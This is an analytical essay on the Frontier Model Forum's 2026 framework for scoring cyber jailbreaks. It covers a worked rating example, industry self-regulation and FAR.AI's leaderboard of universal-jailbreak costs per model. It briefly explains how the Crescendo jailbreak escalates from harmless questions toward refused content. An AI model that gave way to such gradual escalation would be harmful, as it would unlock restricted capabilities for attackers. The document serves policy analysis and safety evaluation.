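In November 2026 the Forum released Version 1.0 of a framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. The Forum defines a jailbreak as a reproducible technique that unlocks capabilities or information a model's safeguards are meant to restrict. One example is Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards content the model would normally refuse, as Kumari describes in *Explained*.

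Assessors score each jailbreak from zero to three in four categories. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale:

| Category | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools attackers already have | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
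| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated task |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two categories measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical.

Suppose a researcher finds wording that makes a model perform one restricted task. The results are clearly better than those of existing tools but worse than the unrestricted model's, so the capability gain is 2. The technique works on several targets but only for that task, so its scope is 1. A knowledgeable user has to correct the model repeatedly, so ease of deployment is 1. Someone has posted the technique on a public website, so ease of discovery is 3.

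Severity: 2 + 1 = 3 out of 6

Likelihood: 1 + 3 = 4 out of 6

Total: 7 out of 12

Another assessor might reasonably score the capability gain as 1. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and until it has, a one-point difference shouldn't be treated as very meaningful.

Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. If a free open model can do the same task for anyone a year later, the capability gain falls to zero and the overall rating falls with it, even though the technique still works as well as before. A company should handle a jailbreak rated zero through its normal policies, since it may still be harmful.

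Anthropic had used the same kind of moving baseline in a draft scale in July. Its example was a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would not count at all today because every scanner detects it.

The moving baseline helps companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first, but it also makes one developer's rating depend on other developers' safeguards. If a rival's model readily helps with a task, a jailbreak that unlocks the same task in another developer's model adds little and scores low. Every developer could then have a reason to treat the problem as minor, even while attackers get the help they want.

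A jailbreak with the top score for capability gain gives an attacker roughly what stolen weights would. The scale therefore also roughly shows how much an attacker could gain without stealing anything. If top-scoring jailbreaks are public and require few resources, some attackers have less reason to go after the weights.

The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on it before then. A rating scale is also useful only if researchers report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to do so.

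### Why so little about weights?

The Forum has published more on misuse than on weight protection. In April 2025 its *AI Security Workstream* page listed only two publications, the 2024 baseline and the brief on AI for cyber defence. Most of the Forum's 2026 publications dealt with other subjects.

Confidentiality may explain part of this. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to share some resources privately because they are too sensitive to publish, and these could include advice on protecting weights. But secrecy is a poor reason for leaving out attacker classes and levels. RAND has published its 262 controls without exposing any company's weaknesses, and naming the attackers that weights should be protected against would reveal even less.

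Meserole offers another explanation, telling Congress that the novelty of frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices". Many important controls are old, and the Forum may see little point in repeating NIST's guidance. But in its 2024 brief, the Forum said companies also needed practices tailored to frontier AI, and it promised to document them. Some of RAND's proposals, such as the sealed device for weights, would also be new.

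All six members want to prevent theft of their weights, so they have good reason to help each other with security. They probably have less reason to publish a demanding standard, because European law requires "adequate" cybersecurity and a regulator could treat anything the industry's own body recommends as the minimum. A company that fell short would then have to spend more or justify the shortfall.

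Guidance on misuse can also cost members money, since it may lead them to refuse paying customers, but they need it for their own frameworks. A shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks could be commercially useful, because a minor jailbreak is less likely to lead to a product being withdrawn if companies and officials agree on how serious it is. Anthropic proposed such a scale when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after a brief suspension. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes the suspension to export controls.

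Distillation, which threatens members' sales, has also received more attention than weight theft. The Forum published its brief on the day Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Meserole's testimony has a section on distillation but none on the theft of weights. The Forum may be following its members' commercial concerns, or it may be responding to the attacks it can see, since no confirmed theft of weights has become public. A small staff, and perhaps an empty security post, could also explain the difference in attention.

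### Can the industry set its own rules?

Critics of self-regulation worry that companies will write rules they can easily meet. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to assess what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to. They note that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. The Forum says it pioneered the frameworks and publishes guidance on how to carry them out. Its member companies therefore influence the frameworks used to judge them.

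Another criticism is that most of the evidence about companies comes from the companies themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, says that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show how they compare with a rival's. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on four models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

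The results, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), differed greatly even among Forum members. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200. It found 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 for a working one:

$14,200 ÷ $278 ≈ 51

This came 16 months after the three companies had agreed to share information about jailbreaks. The techniques were already public, and other developers had shown they could defend against them, so a lack of information was probably not Google's main problem. A company that receives a warning doesn't have to act on it. The test can't show whether Gemini would have done worse without the agreement, and it didn't measure how well Google protects its weights. xAI, which is not a Forum member, did worse than Google. A universal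 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58.

Meserole defends the Forum by arguing that powerful models create a need for trusted channels through which the industry can share what it knows. Companies may tell a body they fund things they would not tell a regulator or a critic. He also argues that building on existing relationships is quicker than creating new institutions. The record partly supports him. The Forum set up the sharing agreement before any law required one, and its comparison of cyber thresholds made differences between its members easy to see.

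Meserole said he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", yet he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels, one of which the Forum runs, rather than create entirely new ones. The advice may be sound, but it also suits the Forum and its members.

The Forum can help willing companies learn from each other, but it has shown no sign that it can make a reluctant one improve. Directors from outside the industry could press for stronger guidance, but they would still have no power over a member's systems. Forcing a company to improve would require the authority to inspect and penalise it, and the six competitors that fund the Forum are unlikely to give it that authority.
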